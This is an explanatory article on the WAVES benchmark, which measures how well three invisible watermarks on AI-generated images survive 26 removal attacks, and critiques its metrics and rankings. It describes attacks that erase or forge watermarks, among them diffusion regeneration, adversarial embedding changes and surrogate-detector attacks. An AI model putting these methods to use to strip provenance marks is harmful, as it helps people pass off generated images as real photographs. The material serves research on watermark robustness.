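# WAVES: a benchmark for testing how well image watermarks survive removal attempts

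## What is WAVES, and which watermarks does it test?

WAVES (Watermark Analysis via Enhanced Stress-testing) is a benchmark for invisible image watermarks, which are hidden signals that people do not notice but a matching detector can read. A group around Furong Huang at the University of Maryland posted the first version in January 2024 and the final one in June, then presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July. An, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran 26 attacks on watermarked images and recorded how often a detector still found the watermark and how badly each attack damaged the image. They count any change to a watermarked image as an attack, whether it is a harmless crop or a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark.

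One reason to watermark AI-generated images is that the alternative, looking for traces a generator leaves by accident, works poorly. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) report in *The Stable Signature* that the best forensic method they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one ordinary image in a hundred. At that rate, a platform receiving a billion images a day would wrongly flag some ten million of them. A watermark gives the detector a known signal to search for, so false alarms can be far rarer.

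That advantage lasts only as long as the mark does. Websites compress pictures and users crop them, which can damage the mark, and anyone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph has a reason to remove it. If a detector finds no watermark, the image could be a photograph that never had one or a generated image that lost it. Google has put its hidden watermark, SynthID, into more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. In October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced a public website that checks files for SynthID, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

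### Detection and identification

WAVES tests watermarks on two tasks, detection and identification. Detection means deciding whether an image carries the watermark, while identification means deciding which user's message it carries, so that a company can trace a deepfake to the account that made it.

Fernandez and colleagues explain the statistics behind both. Suppose the watermark is a string of 48 bits. The detector extracts 48 bits from an image, counts how many match the owner's string, and flags the image if the count reaches a threshold. Bits extracted from an unmarked image should behave like coin tosses, so about 24 will match by chance. A threshold of 41 keeps the false alarm rate below one in a million, and the detector can still flag a watermarked image after an attack flips seven bits.

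For identification, the owner gives each user a different string and compares the extracted bits with all of them, so an unmarked image has more chances to match one by accident. If the false-alarm rate for one string is *p*, the rate for *N* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly *N* × *p* when *p* is small. To keep this rate below one in a million with 1,000 users, the owner has to raise the threshold from 41 matching bits to 44, which allows only four errors. Damage to an image can therefore prevent the owner from tracing it to the user who made it, even when the owner can still detect that it is AI-made.

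### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Two of the three main watermarks in WAVES work inside the image generator. Stable Signature needs a latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion. Tree-Ring also works with diffusion models that handle pixels directly, but WAVES tests it on Stable Diffusion. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced latent diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation by doing most of the work on a compressed representation of each image instead of on its pixels.

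The compression comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. Its encoder turns an image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent representation, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that array. To make a new picture, the generator starts with a latent array of random noise. A separate network, trained to estimate the noise in such an array, removes the noise over a few dozen steps, each guided by the user's text prompt. The decoder then turns the clean array into pixels.

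DDIM, a common way of running the steps, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture. This also makes it possible to run the steps approximately in reverse, from a picture back to its starting noise.

A watermark can be added at several points in this sequence. A post-processing watermark is added to the finished image, so it works with any generator and with ordinary photographs, but it sometimes leaves visible artifacts. An in-processing watermark is added during generation, by changing either the model or the starting noise, and largely avoids such artifacts. An and colleagues chose one scheme for each of these three methods.

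### StegaStamp: a mark on the finished image

StegaStamp is the post-processing scheme. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) designed it for printed photographs, not AI-generated images. They wanted a photograph to work like an invisible QR code, so that a phone pointed at it would open a web address hidden in the image.

An encoder network takes a 400 by 400 pixel image and a 100-bit message, and produces a faint pattern that the system adds to the image. A decoder network takes the marked image and returns the 100 bits. Tancik and colleagues trained the two networks together, penalising the encoder for visible changes and both networks for wrongly decoded bits.

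The robustness comes from training, during which the program damaged each image at random before passing it to the decoder, to imitate the effects of a printer and a hand-held camera. It moved the corners by up to 10 percent of the image's width to simulate a camera held at an angle, then added blur from motion and poor focus, shifted the colours and brightness, added noise and applied JPEG compression. Each step was differentiable, meaning that the program could calculate how a small change in the encoder's pattern would affect the decoder's errors after the damage. It could therefore adjust the encoder to produce patterns that survive such damage.

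In a test with 18 combinations of a camera with a printer or screen, the decoder recovered 98.7 percent of the bits on average. But the damage applied to images during training did not include large rotations or heavy crops.

### Stable Signature: a mark in the decoder

Stable Diffusion's public code added its watermark after generating an image, so a user could turn the watermark off by disabling a single line. Fernandez and colleagues designed Stable Signature to address this weakness of post-processing. It changes the VAE decoder so that every image the decoder produces carries the mark, with no separate marking step to delete.

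The method has two phases. In the first, the researchers train an encoder to hide bits in ordinary images and an extractor to recover them, much as in StegaStamp. The training edits include crops and JPEG compression. The researchers then discard the encoder and adjust the extractor's outputs, because the raw bits it returned for unmarked images were biased and correlated. Without the adjustment, the coin-toss calculation above would have given wrong false-alarm rates.

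In the second phase, they fix a 48-bit signature and fine-tune the VAE decoder, leaving the diffusion steps unchanged. A training image goes through the VAE encoder and the modified decoder, and the extractor tries to read the signature from the result. Training pushes the decoder to produce images that look like the original decoder's output and from which the extractor reads the right bits. This takes 100 rounds, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor.

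To tell users apart, a provider fine-tunes a separate decoder for each one. Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 decoders for their test. Reading the mark requires only the extractor and the list of signatures, not another run of the generator.

### Tree-Ring: a mark in the starting noise

Tree-Ring changes the noise from which generation begins, without altering the model or editing the finished image. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, describe it as the first truly invisible watermark. They reason that the marked picture is a different picture the model could have produced anyway, perhaps with a slightly different layout, so there is no added pattern to see.

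The mark sits in the Fourier transform of the noise, which represents the noise as a sum of waves. In the usual layout, the slowest waves lie at the centre. Wen and colleagues overwrite a small disc around that centre with concentric rings, each holding one constant value, and convert the result back into ordinary noise. They draw the ring values from the same bell-shaped distribution as the noise, so the generator's input stays close to what it normally receives. Generation then proceeds as usual, and the method needs no training.

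To detect the watermark, the owner reverses the generation process. With a latent diffusion model, the owner converts the image to a latent array with the VAE encoder, then runs the DDIM steps in reverse to estimate the starting noise. The prompt is normally unknown by then, so Wen and colleagues use an empty one. A Fourier transform of the recovered noise should show the rings. The detector computes the average difference between the recovered and original values inside the disc, and reports a watermark if the difference is small enough. Detection requires the model, and its accuracy depends on how well the reversed steps recover the noise.

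The watermark uses rings because rotating an array also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after rotation. In the experiments, much of this benefit carried over even though an attacker rotates the final picture and not the noise. Wen and colleagues measured it with the AUC, the probability that a marked image scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. After a rotation of 75 degrees, the AUC was 0.935 with rings, compared with 0.486 for a disc filled with unstructured random values.

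Tree-Ring uses a ring pattern as its watermark instead of a string of bits, and Wen and colleagues left open whether there would be enough distinguishable patterns to give every user a different one. WAVES tests Tree-Ring on both detection and identification.

### Why these three, and what earlier tests had left unclear

An and colleagues picked StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring because earlier studies had already shown that the main alternatives were easy to defeat. Ordinary edits could erase some of them, and others failed when an attacker rebuilt the image with a generative model. The benchmark's main results therefore cover the stronger watermarks published by 2023. Two of the eleven WAVES authors, Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, had created Tree-Ring. It still did badly against adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to mislead a neural network.

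An appendix adds two more post-processing schemes. DWT-DCT, the older technique that Stable Diffusion's public code used, hides its message in the frequency components of a finished image. MBRS is a neural encoder and decoder trained on a mixture of real and simulated JPEG compression.

All three main schemes had done well in their inventors' own tests, but those tests differed too much to show which watermark was the most robust.

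| Test | Measure | False alarms allowed | Changes to the image | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tancik and colleagues on StegaStamp | Share of bits read correctly | None set | Printing or display, then photographing | 1,890 photographs of 105 marked images |
| Fernandez and colleagues on Stable Signature | Share of marked images detected | As few as one in a billion | Crop to a tenth of the image, brighter image, or a milder crop with brightening and JPEG | 1,000 images for each of ten signatures |
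| Wen and colleagues on Tree-Ring | AUC and share of marked images detected | One in a hundred | Rotation, JPEG, crop, blur, noise, colour change | 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images per run, five runs |

In the headline results, Stable Signature detected 84 percent of images after a crop that kept only a tenth of the picture, and Tree-Ring with rings detected 69 percent on average across unedited images and six kinds of edit. Tree-Ring's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean it performs worse, because the two results come from different sets of edits and their false-alarm limits differ by a factor of ten million. The false-alarm rates were also obtained differently. Fernandez and colleagues calculated theirs from the coin-toss model because one in a billion is too rare to count in an experiment of that size. Wen and colleagues compared Tree-Ring with three other watermarks, but not with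 StegaStamp or Stable Signature.

Some inventors also demonstrated their watermarks against extreme edits, such as cropping away 90 percent of an image or blurring it heavily. An and colleagues considered such settings unreasonable and used milder ones, because an attacker gains little from removing a watermark if doing so ruins the image. WAVES therefore scores image quality alongside detection. It also holds every scheme to the same limit of one false alarm per thousand unmarked images.

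The complaint about incompatible tests was already old. Martin Kutter and Fabien Petitcolas had proposed a fair benchmark for image watermarks in 1999, when the main concern was copyright. Wen and colleagues credit them with insisting that researchers measure false alarms for every scheme and plot them against successful detections on attacked images. WAVES applies that requirement to AI-generated images and adds attacks that use neural networks to rebuild an image or work out which pixels to change.

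## How does WAVES score a watermark and an attack?

WAVES tests every pairing of a watermark and an attack in the same way. It generates watermarked images, attacks them at several strengths, runs the watermark's detector on the attacked images, and plots the detection rate against the damage to their quality.

### The images and the attack strengths

The test uses three sets of 5,000 images with accompanying text prompts. DiffusionDB contains images people made with Stable Diffusion, MS-COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the third set comes from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3. An and colleagues filtered the images using an automatic aesthetics score. They use these unwatermarked images as a reference for the detector's output. To produce an equal number of watermarked images, they give the prompts to Stable Diffusion.

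In the original Tree-Ring experiments, the unmarked images came from the same model as the marked ones. The mixture of unmarked images in WAVES is closer to what a detector would process on the web, and An and colleagues consider it a harder test. They describe the reference images as independent of the model under test, but this is only partly true because the DiffusionDB images also came from Stable Diffusion.

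WAVES runs each attack at a range of strengths. JPEG quality settings range from 90 down to 10, and regeneration with a diffusion model runs for 40 to 200 steps of adding and removing noise. The adversarial attacks can change each pixel by at most 2, 4, 6 or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

### Measuring detection

The main measure is TPR@0.1%FPR, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It is the share of watermarked images that the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand. With 5,000 unmarked images, that means five are flagged. A platform that checked a million unmarked images at the same rate would wrongly flag 1,000.

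An and colleagues rejected several more familiar measures. Bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly, does not measure how often the detector would flag an unmarked image. The same bit accuracy can also mean different things for different watermarks. If bits from unmarked images behave like coin tosses, a 48-bit Stable Signature message needs 36 matching bits, or 75 percent, to keep false alarms below one in a thousand, while a 100-bit StegaStamp message needs only 66 percent. Bit accuracy cannot be used for Tree-Ring at all, because that watermark has no message bits.

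A p-value would work for all three. In this case, the p-value is the probability that a random message would match the recovered one better than the true message does. But to calculate it, one has to assume what the detector recovers from unmarked images, and that assumption differs between watermarks. The same p-value cutoff could therefore allow different numbers of false alarms in practice.

The AUC requires neither a threshold nor such an assumption, but it summarises performance over all false-alarm rates, including ones too high to be useful. For example, a detector that scores 2 percent of unmarked images above every watermarked image, and the other 98 percent below every watermarked image, has a high AUC of 0.98. But to hold false alarms to 0.1 percent, the owner would have to set the threshold above every watermarked image's score, so the detector would miss them all.

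Counting false alarms directly avoids these problems, but the threshold is then based on only five images. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of five runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.23 percent. This assumes each dataset has its own threshold, which seems likely because An and colleagues report results separately for each dataset. Even if they pooled all three, the threshold would be based on only 15 images. The uncertainty matters little when an attack destroys nearly all the watermarks or almost none, but it can shift the results for attacks between those extremes.

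In An and colleagues' formal definition of detection, the detector must not flag an unmarked image, even after an attack. But in the workflow they describe, they attack only the watermarked images and compare them with the reference set. If blurring or compressing an ordinary photograph raises its detector score, the false-alarm rate for edited photographs will be higher than 0.1 percent.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark covering 32 watermarks, uses the coin-toss model to calculate the threshold from the message length instead of measuring it. This suits its smaller samples, because with 1,000 images from each of two datasets, a measured threshold would depend on a single image per dataset. But the calculated threshold is reliable only if the model fits the extractor's outputs, and it did not fit those of Stable Signature until Stable Signature's inventors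 corrected them.

### Measuring identification

For identification, WAVES compares the message recovered from an image with every user's message and attributes the image to the user whose message is closest. The score is the share of images attributed to the right user. WAVES simulates 100, 1,000 and one million users, and accuracy falls as the number grows. After diffusion regeneration, for example, the detector finds StegaStamp's mark in 94.3 percent of images on average across the tested strengths, but with a million users it traces only 76.6 percent to the right user.

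The method always attributes an image to a user, whereas Fernandez and colleagues do so only if enough bits match. The WAVES score therefore measures how often the owner correctly traces a watermarked image, but not how often the owner would blame a user for an image that never had a watermark.

### Measuring damage to the image

An and colleagues tried ten quality metrics and dropped two, Watson-DFT and CLIP-Score, because neither reflected the damage most attacks caused. The remaining eight fall into four groups.

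| Group | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), structural similarity (SSIM), normalized mutual information (NMI) | How closely the pixels match those of the image before the attack |
| Distribution distance | Fréchet inception distance (FID) and a version using the image-and-text model CLIP (CLIP-FID) | How much the attacked images differ, as a set, from the images before the attack |
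| Perceptual distance | Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) | How much the two images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them |
| Quality assessment | Change in aesthetics score, change in artifacts score | How an automatic rating of the image's appeal and visible flaws changes |

These metrics use different scales, and a high value is good for some and bad for others. WAVES first orients them all so that a higher value means more damage. For each metric, it then collects the values for all attacked images, across the 26 attacks, three watermarks and three datasets, and rescales them so that the 10th percentile becomes 0.1 and the 90th percentile becomes 0.9.

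As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of attacked images have an LPIPS below 0.05 and 90 percent have one below 0.45. An image with an LPIPS of 0.15 is a quarter of the way between those points, so its normalized score is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3. WAVES averages the normalized metrics within each group and then averages the four groups. If the groups score 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the normalized quality degradation is 0.3. LPIPS counts three times as much as PSNR because it is the only metric in its group, while PSNR shares its group with two others.

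Scores can exceed 1. Blur, the most damaging attack, averages about 1.2. The scale only compares an attack with the others in WAVES, so a low score does not mean that a viewer would find the image acceptable.

This makes scores hard to compare across studies. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), which proposes removing a watermark by adding a new one, uses the same formula but takes the 10 and 90 percent points from its own attacked images, so a score of 0.3 there may not represent the same damage as 0.3 in WAVES. Even within one study, adding a few very destructive attacks could stretch the scale of some metrics more than others. That would change how much each metric contributes to the average, and attacks with similar scores could swap ranks.

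Recomputing the original scale would require either the quality measurements behind it or the attacked images. The WAVES page from An and colleagues on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, links to the models and the paper, but it still has a January 2024 notice that the data "will be released soon".

### From plots to rankings

For each watermark, WAVES plots a graph with quality degradation on the horizontal axis and detection on the vertical axis. Each attack is a curve through its tested strengths, averaged over the three datasets. As an attack gets stronger, its curve usually moves right because the images get worse, and it moves down if detection gets worse. An attacker wants the curve to drop near the left edge, where the images have lost little quality.

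To turn the curves into a ranking, WAVES uses two detection levels, 95 percent and 70 percent. Q@0.95P is the quality degradation when an attack lowers detection to 95 percent, and Q@0.7P is the same for 70 percent. If no tested strength lowers detection to the level, the value is infinity. If every tested strength lowers it below the level, the value is minus infinity. Avg P and Avg Q are the average detection rate and average quality degradation over all strengths.

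On all four measures, a lower number means a stronger attack. WAVES ranks attacks by Q@0.95P and breaks ties with Q@0.7P, Avg P and Avg Q, in that order. Values less than 0.01 apart count as tied. The identification ranking works the same way, but with levels of 70 and 40 percent in place of 95 and 70.

The results for StegaStamp show how much the order of these measures matters. The table gives its six highest-ranked attacks.

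| Attack on StegaStamp | Rank | Q@0.95P | Q@0.7P | Avg P | Avg Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion regeneration | 1 | 0.331 | infinity | 0.943 | 0.327 |
| Diffusion regeneration using the image's prompt | 1 | 0.333 | infinity | 0.940 | 0.329 |
| Four regenerations in a row | 3 | 0.388 | infinity | 0.909 | 0.477 |
| Two regenerations in a row | 4 | 0.391 | infinity | 0.941 | 0.366 |
| Rotation | 5 | 0.423 | 0.498 | 0.357 | 0.616 |
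| Crop and resize | 6 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.540 | 0.451 |

The top two attacks differ by less than 0.01 on every measure, so they tie for first place. Regenerating an image four times scores the same on Q@0.95P as regenerating it twice, and neither lowers detection to 70 percent, but four regenerations rank higher because they leave fewer images detectable on average. Rotation ranks only fifth, although it cuts average detection to 35.7 percent and the first-place attacks leave it at about 94 percent. Regeneration ranks higher than rotation because it lowers detection to 95 percent with less damage to the image.

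### How much the rankings depend on these choices

Whether regeneration is the stronger attack depends on what the attacker needs. At the 95 percent level, the detector misses only one watermarked image in twenty, and someone who wants to remove the mark from one particular picture would need a much better chance. If WAVES sorted by Q@0.7P first, rotation would lead the StegaStamp ranking. All four diffusion attacks in the table would fall behind six distortion attacks, because none of the four brings detection down to 70 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the levels themselves and that other levels could change the rankings. They picked these two because most of the attack curves cross them.

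An attack's rank also depends on which strengths were tested. Blur ranks fifth against Stable Signature because even its weakest setting takes detection below both levels, which gives it two entries of minus infinity. In that case, the sorting rule doesn't count how much damage the weakest setting does. Blur therefore ranks ahead of regeneration with the kind of VAE that Stable Diffusion uses, although blur's average quality degradation is 1.204, the worst of any attack on that watermark, and the regeneration attack's is just 0.206. A milder version of blur might have produced a finite entry and a lower rank.

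The quality score handles rotation poorly. PSNR and SSIM compare pixels at the same position in both images, so rotating an image by a few degrees gives a poor result even if a viewer can see everything just as clearly. Some penalty is reasonable because rotation can leave empty corners, but these metrics penalize much more than the empty corners. Image similarity makes up a quarter of the combined score. If it overstates rotation's damage by about 0.37, correcting it would erase rotation's disadvantage against diffusion regeneration at the 95 percent level.

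An and colleagues defend the combined score by noting that the eight metrics rank attacks in nearly the same order. They show this for nine attacks on Tree-Ring, using DiffusionDB images and the 95 percent level. This is some evidence that no single metric drives the ranking, but the test covers only one watermark and one dataset. All eight metrics are also computed automatically, so their agreement does not establish that people would judge the damage the same way.

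To compare the watermarks, An and colleagues use a radar plot with seven axes, one for each category of attack. Each axis shows a watermark's average detection in that category, excluding attack strengths with a quality degradation of 0.8 or more. The seven points form a polygon, and the researchers use its area as a measure of overall robustness. StegaStamp has the largest area, followed by Tree-Ring and then Stable Signature.

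The polygon's area depends on the order of the axes. For example, a watermark might score 1 in three categories and 0 in the other four. If the 1s are on adjacent axes, the polygon has a visible area, but if zeros separate them, the same scores produce three lines with no area.

Averages avoid this problem. The mean Avg P over all 26 attacks, at every strength, is 0.89 for StegaStamp, 0.73 for Tree-Ring and 0.67 for Stable Signature, the same order as in the radar plot. Averaging within each of the seven categories first, so that each category counts equally, gives 0.92, 0.67 and 0.66. StegaStamp leads clearly on both averages, but Tree-Ring's advantage over Stable Signature nearly disappears when the categories count equally.

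## Which watermarks failed under which attacks, and why?

Every scheme in WAVES failed badly under at least one attack. Rotating the image defeated StegaStamp in most cases, rebuilding the image with a diffusion model erased Stable Signature almost completely, and small computed pixel changes removed about half of the Tree-Ring marks. Each scheme's weaknesses come from where it puts its mark and how its detector reads it.

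The 26 attacks fall into four families. None requires the attacker to know which watermarking method the owner uses, and most require no inside knowledge.

| Family | Attacks | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion (12) | Rotation, crop and resize, erasing a patch, brightness, contrast, blur, noise, JPEG compression, and four combinations of these | Nothing |
| Regeneration (6) | Rebuilding the image with either of two kinds of VAE, or with a diffusion model once, once with the prompt, twice, or four times | Usually nothing; the image's prompt for one attack, and the generator's VAE encoder for one setting of another |
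| Adversarial embedding (5) | Small pixel changes computed against one of five image encoders | The generator's VAE encoder for one attack, nothing for the others |
| Surrogate detector (3) | Small pixel changes computed against a detector the attacker has trained | Many watermarked images, and for one attack also unmarked images from the same generator |

Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are the share of watermarked images detected, averaged over all tested strengths of an attack.

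### Distortions

The detectors still found at least 99.7 percent of the watermarks after changes to brightness or contrast, or after a patch of the image was erased. Other ordinary edits reduced detection much more.

| Edit | StegaStamp | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 35.7% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Crop and resize | 54.0% | 99.5% | 33.2% |
| Blur | 41.4% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
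| Noise | 100% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| JPEG compression | 99.8% | 79.3% | 92.9% |

An and colleagues nevertheless describe all three schemes as relatively robust to distortions. They are summarising their radar plot, which leaves out settings that degrade image quality by more than 0.8. This cut-off matters a lot for blur, which reduces detection to 95 percent only at a degradation of 0.848 for StegaStamp and 0.861 for Tree-Ring. But rotation reduces StegaStamp's detection to 70 percent at 0.498, well within the plot's range. That failure is hard to see because the plot averages rotation with seven other single edits, most of which StegaStamp survives.

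StegaStamp's results reflect its training, which covered noise and JPEG compression but not large rotations or heavy crops. In Tancik and colleagues' system, a separate network first finds the marked picture within a photograph and straightens it, because the decoder alone can correct only small changes of perspective. Rotating or cropping a file moves the hidden pattern away from the position the decoder was trained to read. The missing content is probably not the main problem with crops, since the decoder still detected every mark after WAVES erased part of the image.

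Stable Signature depends on its training in the same way. When Fernandez and colleagues trained an extractor without simulated edits, it read 56 percent of the bits correctly after a 90-degree rotation, which is close to guessing, while an extractor trained with such edits read 99 percent. Its complete failure under blur is still surprising, because Fernandez and colleagues had recovered 94 percent of the bits after a median filter, which also smooths an image.

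WAVES sets a strict false-alarm limit, so Tree-Ring's poor result under rotation may be consistent with the high AUC of 0.935 that Wen and colleagues measured. However, *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reimplemented Tree-Ring and measured an AUC of only 0.463 under rotation. It attributes this result to the image's latent representation, which does not necessarily rotate with the pixels, so the rings in the recovered noise no longer match the originals.

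Cropping probably causes a different mismatch. WAVES enlarges the cropped image to full size, and enlarging an image shrinks its Fourier transform. If the same happens to the recovered noise, the rings move towards the centre and no longer line up with the detector's reference pattern.

Combining edits did not always make a stronger attack, because An and colleagues used milder versions of each edit in the combinations. Stable Signature's detection rate was 93.7 percent under the combined geometric edits but 59.4 percent under rotation alone.

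### Regeneration

A regeneration attack converts an image to a latent representation, usually adds noise, and uses a generative model to rebuild the image. The result looks much like the original, but the model has generated every pixel.

One pass through a diffusion model cut the detection rate of Stable Signature to 0.1 percent. The image generator's modified VAE decoder adds this watermark as a faint pattern. When an attacker encodes the finished image, the latent representation keeps the picture's content but little of the pattern. The attacker's decoder doesn't add the watermark back, so the rebuilt image lacks it.

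Fernandez and colleagues had already found this weakness in Stable Signature. They erased the watermark by passing an image through the generator's own VAE with the original decoder, and the result stayed close to the unmarked version, with a PSNR above 29 decibels. Erasing it with unrelated autoencoders damaged the image more, lowering the PSNR below 26 decibels. Similarly, in WAVES, Stable Signature's detection rate was 51.6 percent against a VAE built for image compression, but only 21.7 percent against the kind that Stable Diffusion uses.

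StegaStamp held up much better, with detection above 90 percent even after four diffusion passes. A theorem helps to explain the difference. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, considered any watermark that changes an image's pixels by at most a distance Δ. Let *L* describe how much the attacker's encoder stretches or shrinks that change, and let σ be the amount of noise the attacker adds. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share ε of unmarked images that have gone through the same process. Then it must miss at least this share of the watermarked ones:

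Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − *L*Δ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The important quantity is *L*Δ/σ, the size of the watermark relative to the noise. With one false alarm per thousand, no detector can find more than 1.8 percent of the marks at a ratio of 1. The limit rises to about 46 percent at a ratio of 3 and about 97 percent at a ratio of 5.

A watermark can resist regeneration by changing the image more, as StegaStamp does. Zhao and colleagues measured a PSNR of 28.5 decibels between photographs with and without its mark, compared with 39 to 42 for three other post-processing schemes, and saw blurring in the marked images. An attacker can respond by adding more noise, but that also changes the image more.

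The theorem does not settle whether Tree-Ring survives regeneration, because Tree-Ring produces a different picture instead of altering a finished one. Zhao and colleagues proposed such watermarks as a possible defence, and in their test the detector found between 99.4 and 100 percent of Tree-Ring images after regeneration. In WAVES, An and colleagues detected only 61.2 percent after one diffusion pass and 44.3 percent after four, and concluded that Tree-Ring is not robust to this kind of attack.

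Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm in a hundred, ten times as many as WAVES, and tried each attack on Tree-Ring at a single strength. Attack strength cannot explain the disagreement, because even the mildest diffusion setting in WAVES, which is milder than Zhao's, took detection below 95 percent. WAVES's stricter false-alarm limit is a more likely cause. WAVES also rebuilt the images with an older version of Stable Diffusion than the one that generated them, which may have disturbed the recovered noise more.

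Giving the diffusion model the original prompt lowered Tree-Ring's detection only slightly, from 61.2 to 60.1 percent. The VAE attacks were weaker, leaving detection at 83.2 and 99.0 percent.

### Adversarial embedding attacks

An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an image, and a VAE's latent representation is one example. An attacker can alter an embedding greatly with small, well-chosen changes to the pixels. For an image *x* and an encoder *f*, the attacker looks for an image *x′* that maximizes the distance ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ without changing any pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

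The attack works well against Tree-Ring because Tree-Ring's detector relies on the generator's VAE encoder, so a wrong latent representation leads to the wrong starting noise. When the attacker used the same VAE as the generator, average detection fell to 44.8 percent, and to nearly zero at the strongest setting. An and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows one component of the system.

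The other four attacks are black-box and use different encoders, so the attacker hopes that changes computed for one network will also mislead another. The most successful used a VAE with a different architecture trained on the same images. It left Tree-Ring at 88.8 percent, while the other three left it between 93.2 and 95.3 percent.

Stable Signature and StegaStamp stayed at 99.7 percent or higher against all five attacks. Their detectors read the mark directly from the pixels and do not use the generator's VAE encoder, so Stable Signature's VAE is a weakness only when the attacker uses it to rebuild the whole image.

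Because of these results, An and colleagues advise companies against using publicly available VAEs in watermarked generators. They point out that DALL·E 3 used one, according to OpenAI's own paper. This possible weakness is inferred, because WAVES used DALL·E 3 images only as unmarked references and did not test any watermark used in DALL·E 3. The concern would apply to a service that combined a public VAE with a watermark like Tree-Ring or Stable Signature, but the results give no such reason to worry about StegaStamp.

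A private VAE would help, but how much depends on the watermarking scheme. It would block the strongest embedding attack on Tree-Ring, but attackers could still use diffusion regeneration. The benefit for Stable Signature is harder to judge because WAVES attacked images from one version of Stable Diffusion with another version. Its near-total success does not show that an unrelated model would work as well.

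### Attacks that use a surrogate detector

An attacker who cannot use the real detector can train a substitute, called a surrogate, and compute pixel changes that make the surrogate give wrong results. An and colleagues tried three ways of collecting the training images.

In the first setting, the surrogate learned to separate watermarked from unmarked images made by the same generator. The attack cut Tree-Ring's detection to 49.9 percent and degraded image quality by only 0.145 on average. An and colleagues consider this setting unrealistic for a commercial service, which would presumably watermark every image it generated. In the second, they replaced the unmarked generated images with ordinary photographs, and the attack failed completely. The surrogate had probably learned to tell generated images from photographs, which doesn't require detecting the watermark.

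The third attack requires only watermarked images. The surrogate learns to distinguish between images from two users, each with a different watermark. Both users' images are generated from the same prompts so that the surrogate cannot tell them apart by subject. This attack reduced Tree-Ring's detection to 49.2 percent, again with little visible damage.

None of the three attacks lowered Stable Signature or StegaStamp below 99.8 percent, although every surrogate was nearly 100 percent accurate on images it had not been trained on. A surrogate can tell two sets of images apart by features that the real detector ignores, and changing those features leaves the watermark readable.

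An and colleagues also tried to forge Tree-Ring marks by reversing the first attack, changing unmarked images until the surrogate classified them as watermarked. The real detector still classified them as unmarked, even at the strongest setting. Forging a mark requires moving the recovered noise close to the secret ring values, while removing one only requires moving it far enough away, which many different disturbances will do. When they examined the noise after a removal attack, the rings had disappeared, but the rest of the noise had also changed, about half as much as the marked part. The attack had disturbed the latent representation broadly instead of finding and editing the mark.

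The two-user attack was equally imprecise at framing a chosen user. With 100 users and the strongest setting, only 0.7 percent of one user's images were traced to the intended victim. An and colleagues see this as a possible direction for future attacks, but the figure could be similar if the errors were spread at random over the other 99 users.

Other methods can forge Tree-Ring marks, even though this forgery failed. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) did so with one watermarked image and an unrelated model. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) explains that this works because the rings survive when a different model recovers the noise.

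### Tracing images to users

With a million users, the owner could trace 76.6 percent of StegaStamp images to a user after one diffusion pass, but only 25.8 percent of Tree-Ring images and no Stable Signature images. After JPEG compression, the owner could detect the watermark in 92.9 percent of Tree-Ring images but trace only 70.0 percent. After the combined geometric edits, the owner could detect it in 93.7 percent of Stable Signature images but trace only 51.9 percent.

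According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), the developers of RingID, a successor to Tree-Ring, found that the original method also has trouble telling different ring patterns apart, so it can support few distinct users. WAVES suggests that this difficulty depends heavily on how well the detector recovers the noise. Among a million users, the owner could still trace 98.6 percent of Tree-Ring images after part of each image was erased, which barely affects the mark, but only 9.4 percent after a crop.

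### Two more schemes and the proposed remedies

The additional tests of DWT-DCT and MBRS fit the same pattern. Regeneration and most distortions defeated DWT-DCT, the older frequency-based scheme. MBRS withstood JPEG compression, which its training had emphasised, as well as noise, erasing and changes in brightness or contrast. It failed under regeneration, blur, rotation, cropping and combined distortions. Both schemes were fairly robust to adversarial attacks, which seriously weakened only Tree-Ring among the five schemes.

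An and colleagues suggest training the neural watermarks on a wider range of attacks, including regeneration and adversarial changes. In internal tests, adding blur and rotation to the training of Stable Signature's extractor made it more robust to both but slightly reduced image quality. They also see StegaStamp's demanding training as a possible model for future schemes, although later attacks have defeated StegaStamp too. Training can only partly protect against regeneration, because Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows that no detector, however well trained, can recover a watermark once the noise is large compared with it.

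For Tree-Ring, WAVES recommends a more accurate way of reversing the diffusion steps, because the current method makes errors even on unattacked images. Another idea is to train a network to restore the mark before detection. Restoring the mark could spoil the picture, but only in the owner's temporary copy.

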